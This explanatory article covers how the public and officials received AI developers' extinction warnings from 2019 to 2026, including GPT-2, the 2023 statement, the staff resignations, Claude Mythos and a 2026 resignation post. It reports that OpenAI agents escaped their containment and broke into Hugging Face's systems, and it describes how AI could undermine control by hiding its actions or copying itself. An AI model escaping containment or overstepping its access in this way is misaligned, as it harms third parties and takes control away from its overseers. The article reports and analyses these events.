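# Public fear of human extinction from AI, and how warnings from AI developers are received

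## What AI developers warn of, and how the public response is measured

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly warned in public that the technology could kill everyone. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. In 2023 the chief executives of all three signed a statement that listed human extinction from AI as a risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the companies have continued competing to build more powerful models. A warning from an AI developer (one of these companies, or a person speaking from inside one) therefore comes from a maker of the technology in question.

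In 2015, years before ChatGPT, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* cites that remark alongside the 2023 statement and notes that nobody forced these executives to rank their own product with thermonuclear war. By September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both calling for slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market and was, in Karpf's judgement, winning the race that Amodei wanted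 to slow.

The obvious reply to these warnings, in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, is "Then why are you racing to build it?" Developers give two main answers. The first is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so each presses on even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The second is that it matters who builds the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI would deny people cures and prosperity or leave the technology to authoritarian states, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for a middle way. In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster,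 like a throw of dice, arguing that the danger depends on how carefully people build it.

The audience has little to check such answers against. Axios contrasted a mid-career manager, who uses AI for searches and emails and doesn't understand the fuss, with an Anthropic data scientist, who watches new models improve all day and finds them frightening. When a company spending billions to speed up AI warns of catastrophe, critics tend to conclude that the warning is either hypocrisy or marketing.

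### The two dangers

The warnings describe two routes to mass death. People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, or people might lose control of it.

Misuse means that the AI does what its user asks, and the user wants to do harm. Someone with no training in biology might use a model to get help that once only a specialist could have given, and so make a pathogen. A small group might attack power grids or banks on a scale that previously required a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, classifies this as "malicious use". Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

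In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three conditions that must all be present. The systems must be able to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or copying themselves to other computers. They must tend to use that ability. And people must have deployed them where they can do damage, with access to money, infrastructure or other software.

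Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn from the rewards, so it may pursue goals they did not intend. Newcomers usually find this the hardest part to believe, because it sounds like a claim that machines will come to hate us. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers any better. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Misalignment is harmless in a coin game, but the fear is that people might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds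 human ability in nearly every field. Some of those who worry expect superintelligence to arrive quickly, through AI that helps to build better AI before humans have understood the previous version.

The two dangers can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI to escape human control. But one person who hears that AI could end humanity might think of terrorists with a laboratory, while another might think of a machine that will not shut down. Their answers look the same unless the pollster asks which danger they mean.

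Experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reported that OpenAI paused parts of its development work. The incident fell far short of humanity losing control of its future, but it gave people who had heard only of hypothetical escapes a real example.

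Strictly, extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Speakers switch between the two meanings, and the slang term p(doom), a person's estimated probability of "doom", makes this easy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The estimates it collects include 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Amodei for a "catastrophic outcome". It also includes the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and sceptic, that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. An average of these numbers would not be meaningful because they estimate different events.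 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling".

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known warning, a signed statement that reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its exact wording matters because pollsters and experimenters have reused it ever since.

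The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the main signatories. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed as heads of their companies. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but leaders from Meta did not. The academic signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology signed as well.

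The organisers deliberately kept the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. In the preamble, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern, so that each signatory and reader would know that the others took it seriously too. The statement's brevity attracted signatories who agreed on little else. It gives no probability or date, does not distinguish misuse from loss of control, and recommends no law. People who put the chance of extinction anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two can sign it in good conscience.

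The signatories of the statement compared priorities. The press release went further with its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of two dangers. Someone who agrees with the statement in a poll is, like the signatories, endorsing a priority, so their answer doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

### Who is speaking

Company leaders have the largest financial stake in AI and the most power to act on their own warnings. Unlike a professor, for example, Amodei can delay an Anthropic model.

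Current employees see the same unreleased models but depend on the company for their pay. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them, from several companies, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, and said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and stressed that the signers wanted only to prepare for a possible slowdown and were not yet demanding one. The signers included leaders as well as staff, among them Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in his own blog post, quoted by Axios, writing that no lab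 had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

People who criticise an AI company after resigning no longer draw a salary from it, although some may still own shares. Their knowledge of its work also becomes less current after they leave. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation in September 2026 dominated the news for days, is one of these critics.

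Outside scientists and campaigners, such as Bengio, Russell and the staff of the Center for AI Safety, have no AI model to sell, though a campaign group does need donors and attention. Their main disadvantage is that they lack access to unreleased models. Developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them, Axios noted, and have early data on future ones months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that no outsider can observe. Researchers who study persuasion divide a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. On AI, the speakers with the most direct knowledge tend to be harder to trust because they also have the most at stake.

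### Concern, likelihood, salience and trust

Surveys on public fear of extinction from AI have to measure four things separately, but reports that the public does or does not "fear" it usually conflate them. Concern is how worried a person says they are. Perceived likelihood is how probable the person thinks extinction is, in words or numbers. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things the person cares about or votes on. Trust in the speaker is the person's judgement of whoever issued the warning, and it can vary independently of the other three.

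A week after an AI company warns of extinction, a poll respondent might say she is very worried that AI could wipe out humanity, but put the chance of it happening this century at 2%. Asked which of ten issues will decide her vote, she might rank AI extinction last, below rent and hospital bills. She might also say that she doesn't trust the company that gave the warning at all.

A survey respondent can consistently say that she worries about human extinction from AI, that she puts its probability at 2%, that it won't affect her vote, and that an AI company's warning did not make her more worried. A 2% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 160 million, and it would be reasonable to worry about far less. She may vote on more immediate concerns, such as rent, or see no difference between the candidates on AI. She might have been worried for years before the company's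 warning, because of a film or something Geoffrey Hinton said, or she might distrust the company because it warns of a catastrophe while continuing its work. A headline based on only one of her answers could describe the public as terrified, sceptical, indifferent or cynical, depending on the answer chosen.

Someone may also consistently put the odds of extinction at 30% and report little worry, because they think nothing can be done. Believing that a speaker is sincere is a different kind of trust from wanting that speaker in charge. Karpf, for example, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine and concludes that Amodei should have less power over AI. A survey that asked only "Do you trust Anthropic's chief executive on AI?" would count Karpf as a sceptic without recording the reason for the objection.

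A single poll question can combine several of these measures. The 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Respondents could agree because they were worried, because they believed disaster was probable, or because they were thinking of jobs and democracy rather than extinction. If Hinton's probability is a gut feeling, a probability that a poll respondent gives in ten seconds on the telephone deserves no more weight as a forecast, though it is still a fair record of what that person was willing to say.

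No single method captures all of this. Case histories can show how a particular warning spread and who answered it, but not how people would have received the same warning from someone else. The theory of credible warnings, mostly from economics, can explain when a listener has reason to believe a speaker who gains from being believed. Documented accusations and replies can show what motives critics attribute to developers, and how well those motives fit what the companies have done. Opinion polls can show how many people chose a given answer to a given question in a given month. Open-ended survey answers and online threads can show what people mean when they say they are worried, but seldom how common those thoughts are. Controlled experiments, in which researchers show a warning to randomly chosen participants and withhold it from the rest, can show how much the warning itself changes opinion.

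## Warnings from 2019 to mid-2026 and how each was received

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced that it had built a text generator called GPT-2 and would not release it in full. GPT-2, from the same family as the models that later ran ChatGPT, could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fakery on social media, and spam. It did not mention extinction. OpenAI released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, co-wrote the paper, as did Ilya Sutskever, who left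 OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from the press and does not appear in that post. The day after the post, the Independent published an article by Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Wired ran almost the same headline, and the Guardian told readers in its headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. OpenAI's representatives later tried to correct the record. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, they explained that they had never known this model to be dangerous but had been unsure that it was safe, and that they were concerned about text generators in general.

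Machine-learning researchers mostly objected, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Yann LeCun joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. OpenAI had added to the criticism by briefing selected journalists before it announced the model, and one researcher complained that no scientist he knew of had seen the large model. Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, thought the concern might well be genuine, but argued in a critique on Zeus News that dozens of laboratories could have produced the same thing within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing.

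OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a medium version in May, a larger one in August and the full one in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied what it could do. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a test in which 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped to pick the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

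Critics point to those nine quiet months when they say OpenAI cried wolf. On this point the evidence favours them over the usual reply, which is that staged release was a precaution and that a successful precaution would also leave no misuse to see. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and before November other developers had released larger models. No wave of misuse followed, so OpenAI's restraint can't have been what prevented one. Clark later suspected that the restraint had even backfired, because people copied the model partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

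The other half of the reply, that OpenAI meant to set a precedent, is stronger because OpenAI gave this reason before anyone knew how things would turn out. In its February post, it said it hoped the experiment would inform later decisions about what to publish. Two other groups soon released their own models in stages. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had done little good in this case but might be useful as a precedent (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran one of the institutes that had adopted the practice, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Companies later stopped holding models back and settled on testing them and adding safeguards before release, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts.

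In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less effect than the team had expected. Clark also conceded that OpenAI had run too few experiments to back up its claims. Unlike the boy who cried wolf, OpenAI's staff seem to have believed their warning and got the date wrong, which is a failure of judgement rather than honesty. That difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to act on the next warning.

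OpenAI has moved towards the critics' view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that came from an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, said that no such belief had played any part, and that releasing a model step by step while learning from each step was exactly what OpenAI now recommended. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage also worried the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but said it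 had taught the company to release models gradually.

Altman may be right. But OpenAI makes its money by releasing models, so it benefits if people conclude that its past caution was unnecessary. It may also gain publicity from a warning. Anyone who discounts the 2019 warning because of OpenAI's interests should discount the retraction for the same reason.

### Hinton's departure and the joint statement, 2023

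Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about ten years there, to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 warning, his included the fear that AI could take control and destroy humanity, and he gave up a senior post to voice it. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction at the end of May and has kept up the warnings since.

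The press covered Hinton's departure widely, but it had little political effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes this to timing. ChatGPT was five months old, most coverage of AI expressed astonishment, and there was no public backlash for Hinton's warning to add to. Few people yet had a grievance against the industry, such as a data centre planned near their home.

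The joint statement of 30 May met organised opposition. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported more than 350 signatories and suggested in its headline that the statement "might be more of the same hype". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms that AI already causes, called the statement self-serving and said it distracted from exploited labour, stolen data and the industry's use of resources. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were in effect saying "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing. He was milder in an email to the magazine, writing that most of the signatories "mean well".

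These critics had a different complaint from the researchers who said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too weak to worry about. Baker objected that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, which would apply however powerful the models became. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. He saw the statement as a "coming out" for people in the industry who had held these fears in private.

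The executives who had signed kept developing AI. By February 2024, Amodei had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic, and OpenAI was preparing a video generator. Axios wrote that month that most people ignored or dismissed the idea that AI's creators thought it could wipe out the species, because it seemed "too ludicrous to be true". An earlier open letter, from March 2023, had called for a six-month halt to the development of AI more powerful than OpenAI's best model at the time, but no halt followed.

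### Resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 and 2026

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on the long-term risks of superintelligence. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left after a long dispute over safety and after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Of the two, only Leike publicly accused the company, writing that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

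Outsiders could partly check this, unlike a probability of extinction. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, and about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the company never delivered it. After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, told Fortune that August that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks had gone. These accounts come from former employees and unnamed sources, some of whom may have resented the company, but they are consistent with one another and with what OpenAI did next.

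People in the field still refer to Leike's and Sutskever's resignations from OpenAI. According to Lichtenberg, much of the public saw them as the end of a boardroom dispute that concerned only OpenAI. Their warning became harder to interpret when both men went on to work at other AI companies. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever now runs a new company called Safe Superintelligence. They had concluded that OpenAI was handling the technology badly, but not that people should stop developing it.

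In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a public warning that "the world is in peril". His was the first of these departures from Anthropic, which had presented itself as the careful company. The post had a respectable million or so views within two days but fell far short of becoming a national event. Several polling and tracking organisations found that American opinion on data centres, previously split evenly three ways, shifted to majority opposition in February and March. The limited response to Sharma's warning is some evidence that a hostile public is not enough to make a warning famous, although the shift in opinion had barely started.

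### Claude Mythos, spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public because of the danger of hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

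That same day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the big banks to the Treasury to discuss the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The meeting was easier to arrange because many of the bankers were already in Washington for another one. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had confirmed the meeting on television. German banks consulted their authorities, and the Bank of England said that testing for AI risks had intensified. By June the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, was warning in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that the reaction was pushing the United States towards central control of powerful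 models.

Security experts agreed that Mythos was a real advance but disagreed about how large an advance it was. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with early access, found that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the test targets had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likened this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He told Scientific American that the model was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world (*What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*). Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said that many colleagues saw "pretty much more of the same". He also pointed out that the security staff and vendors who echoed the alarm had their own reasons to stress the worst case.

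The comparison with GPT-2 surfaced within hours. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the user surprisetalk (2026) reposted an old Slate article, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, and others added more examples of hype. Another user in the thread objected that the two cases were not equivalent, since in 2019 OpenAI had held back only the full model files and then published them anyway (Hacker News, 2026). In May, *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) took up an argument by Brian Phillips of The Ringer that the industry had relied on "wildly overwrought claims" from the beginning, and that calling a product too dangerous to release was one of its familiar tactics.

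Unlike OpenAI in 2019, which had asked people to imagine misuse, Anthropic could point to specific bugs. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The maintainers had already fixed that bug. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its findings so that it could later prove it had known of them. Some outsiders had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written bug reports had been laughable until recently, then suddenly became good. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read commentary on AI, granted that calling a model too dangerous "is a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution to prove justified here.

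So GPT-2 made it easier for commentators to dismiss later warnings as advertising, but there is little sign that it influenced decision-makers. The Treasury, the banks and the British testers all acted on Mythos, and experts who played it down, such as Martin and Swire, based their arguments on the state of computer security rather than on GPT-2. It is impossible to know how Mythos would have been received if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2 in 2019.

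Anthropic's next actions gave sceptics more grounds for doubt. On 4 June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, Axios reported. Five days later it put a model called Fable 5 on general sale, at twice the price of its previous top range. Fable 5 and the restricted version of Mythos share the same underlying model. The difference is the safeguards, which pass risky questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, recalled GPT-2 and wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". He makes the case at length in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. On Hacker News, someone proposed a fable called "The Startup Who Cried Unsafe". Another user replied that Anthropic had described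 its extra safety work in detail, and that customers were already complaining about the restrictions.

Marcus's charge is only partly fair. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview but aimed to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and Fable 5 fits that plan. The speed of the release is a better reason for suspicion. Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to selling the model in nine weeks. The public had mainly the company's word that the new safeguards worked, supported by its own evaluations and some outside testing.

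### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Employees of rival companies jointly issued the open letter of 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. Sutskever and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg both signed. The signers asked the US government only for help in preparing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools they wanted as a way to slow down if that ever became necessary.

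Most of the press treated the letter as serious news, with much calmer headlines than in 2019, but outlets differed on what the signers wanted. NBC News accurately reported that scientists had asked for tools to pace AI. Bloomberg's headline described more than 1,100 workers calling for the US "to Pace Tech Growth", which turned a request for the ability to slow AI into a request to slow it. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that collected the coverage, saw the argument itself as a hopeful sign that the world was not "sleepwalking" into the future.

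OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' letter. In its statement, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". In a separate letter days earlier, nearly every major technology company except Anthropic had urged the Trump administration to protect open models, which are hard to restrain because anyone can download them. In early September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a step towards the automation that its chief scientist had asked for help in pacing. It also raised unresolved safety questions in the announcement.

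That week, Bessent gave the administration's answer to the calls for a slowdown. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause", and if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter (Axios). Five months earlier, he had called in the bankers to warn them about Mythos, evidently because he believed Anthropic about the hacking. That belief did not make him any readier to slow AI down.

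### What the cases can and cannot show

One case, the meeting at the Treasury, is enough to disprove the claim that officials ignore whatever an AI company says about the dangers of its own product. Case histories also record what people actually said, and they show that OpenAI never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

These cases are much weaker evidence of what caused each response. Anthropic got a faster response from government in 2026 than Hinton did in 2023, although Hinton had left his employer and Anthropic had a product to sell. The reason might be that evidence counts for more than independence, or that Anthropic warned of a nearer and more familiar danger, to banks that already feared hackers, at a time when Americans had turned against data centres. There are too few cases, and too many differences between any two of them, to tell which difference caused the faster response.

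These cases are also a skewed sample. The warnings are on record because they became famous, or at least because journalists looked back for them when a later one did. An engineer who resigned in protest and drew little attention does not appear, so the cases cannot show how often warnings succeed or what distinguishes successful warnings from failed ones.

The reactions on record come mostly from journalists, experts, officials and people who comment on websites, so they show little about what the public thought. In 2019 The Next Web supposed that the general public had believed the frightening headlines about GPT-2. In 2024 Axios supposed that most people dismissed far graver warnings as absurd, but neither publication cited a survey.

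## The September 2026 resignation that reached 100 million views

Jacob Coxon's warning, posted on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, spread further than any earlier warning from inside an AI company. Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The industry was already nervous. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had argued for slowing down. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that one of its models had made a mathematical breakthrough and that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

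### From Tuesday to Sunday

In seven short posts, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, because executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press and admitted them in private. He said they carry on because many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but thought they must get there first since nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to pace themselves, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they would keep their heads down or demand different conditions.

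Three people still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

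Hubinger's number was soon repeated without some of its context. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger was writing about the next ten years. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) conflated the two periods, giving the risk as over 10% "this decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (The Next Web, 2026) pointed out that the number was one man's estimate, not a company forecast. Some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero.

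By Wednesday evening the story had spread beyond the technology press. PBS News Hour discussed it with a Wall Street Journal reporter. The Euronews article *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) linked the resignation to the summer's escapes by AI agents. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) reported that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind employee, wrote that he had left in June over similar concerns. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

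American politicians of both parties responded within about a day. Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI asking for details of the Hugging Face attack, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI, Reuters reported. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

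The Trump administration was less receptive. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. David Sacks, chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic must delay its planned share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Days earlier, Trump had answered questions about AI safety by stressing the race with China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

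Much of what the legislators proposed predated the post. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his existing push for an AI "kill switch". Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were also already preparing a safety bill. It gained momentum after the post, and people in Congress called it the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The post got politicians talking, but it is harder to name one who changed position because of it.

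On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for a slowdown. On Sunday he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. Axios later reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Amodei shared Coxon's alarm about self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

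To paddo, this meant that Amodei had accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite remedy. That overstates the gap, since Coxon had welcomed pacing agreements between American companies and said only that a ban might prove necessary. They differed more over who should decide. Coxon thought a private company had no business launching such a gamble, while Amodei was still proposing to carry one out carefully.

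It is also unclear whether the post led to the slowdown call. In June, Anthropic had asked for a way to pause, in July staff across the industry had signed their letter, and OpenAI's leaders had issued warnings the weekend before Coxon resigned. Four days is also a short time to write a long essay and get rival chief executives to support it, so some of the work had probably begun earlier.

### What the view count measures

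On the Wednesday, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduced a copy of Coxon's post showing 70 million views. The post passed 150 million on Thursday and stood at 169 million on Sunday, and *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) repeated the Sunday figure two days later. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. By Sunday, Coxon's post had drawn about 28 times as many views as Leike's and about 170 times as many as Sharma's.

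The three posts are not quite comparable. Sharma's views were counted over 48 hours and Coxon's over five days. Leike complained about his employer's priorities and did not predict extinction. Sharma warned of a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. But Coxon's post had tens of millions of views within a day, so the gap in views would remain after any fair adjustment.

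X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it, and one user can add several views. The number of people who saw the post therefore depends on how many times it appeared to each of them on average, which isn't public. At a hypothetical average of three, the 169 million views would have come from about 56 million people, and at five, from about 34 million. The Associated Press nevertheless wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, in a report carried as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Lichtenberg wrote of 100 million accounts. The count also excludes people who saw the story only on television or in a screenshot, so the true audience could be smaller or larger.

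The view count is an even poorer measure of how many people the post persuaded. When Coxon's post had 169 million views, it had about 791,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its million views, or one for every 200, so people reposted it about five times as often per view. Coxon's post also drew fewer likes per view as it spread, falling from one for every 151 in the first 70 million views to one for every 302 in the next 99 million, perhaps because it was reaching people who had already seen it or who cared less.

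A like doesn't always mean agreement. People also like a post out of horror or sympathy for a man who has just left his job, and some repost a claim to mock it. Finding out whether opinion changed requires asking a representative sample the same question before and after.

### Why this warning spread

Commentators offered four main explanations: current staff endorsed Coxon, the public had turned against AI, the models had become frightening, or he got lucky. The staff letter of July 2026 helps test these explanations. Its signers were current employees, the Hugging Face attack was recent news, and hostility to data centres was widespread, yet the letter reached far fewer people than Coxon did.

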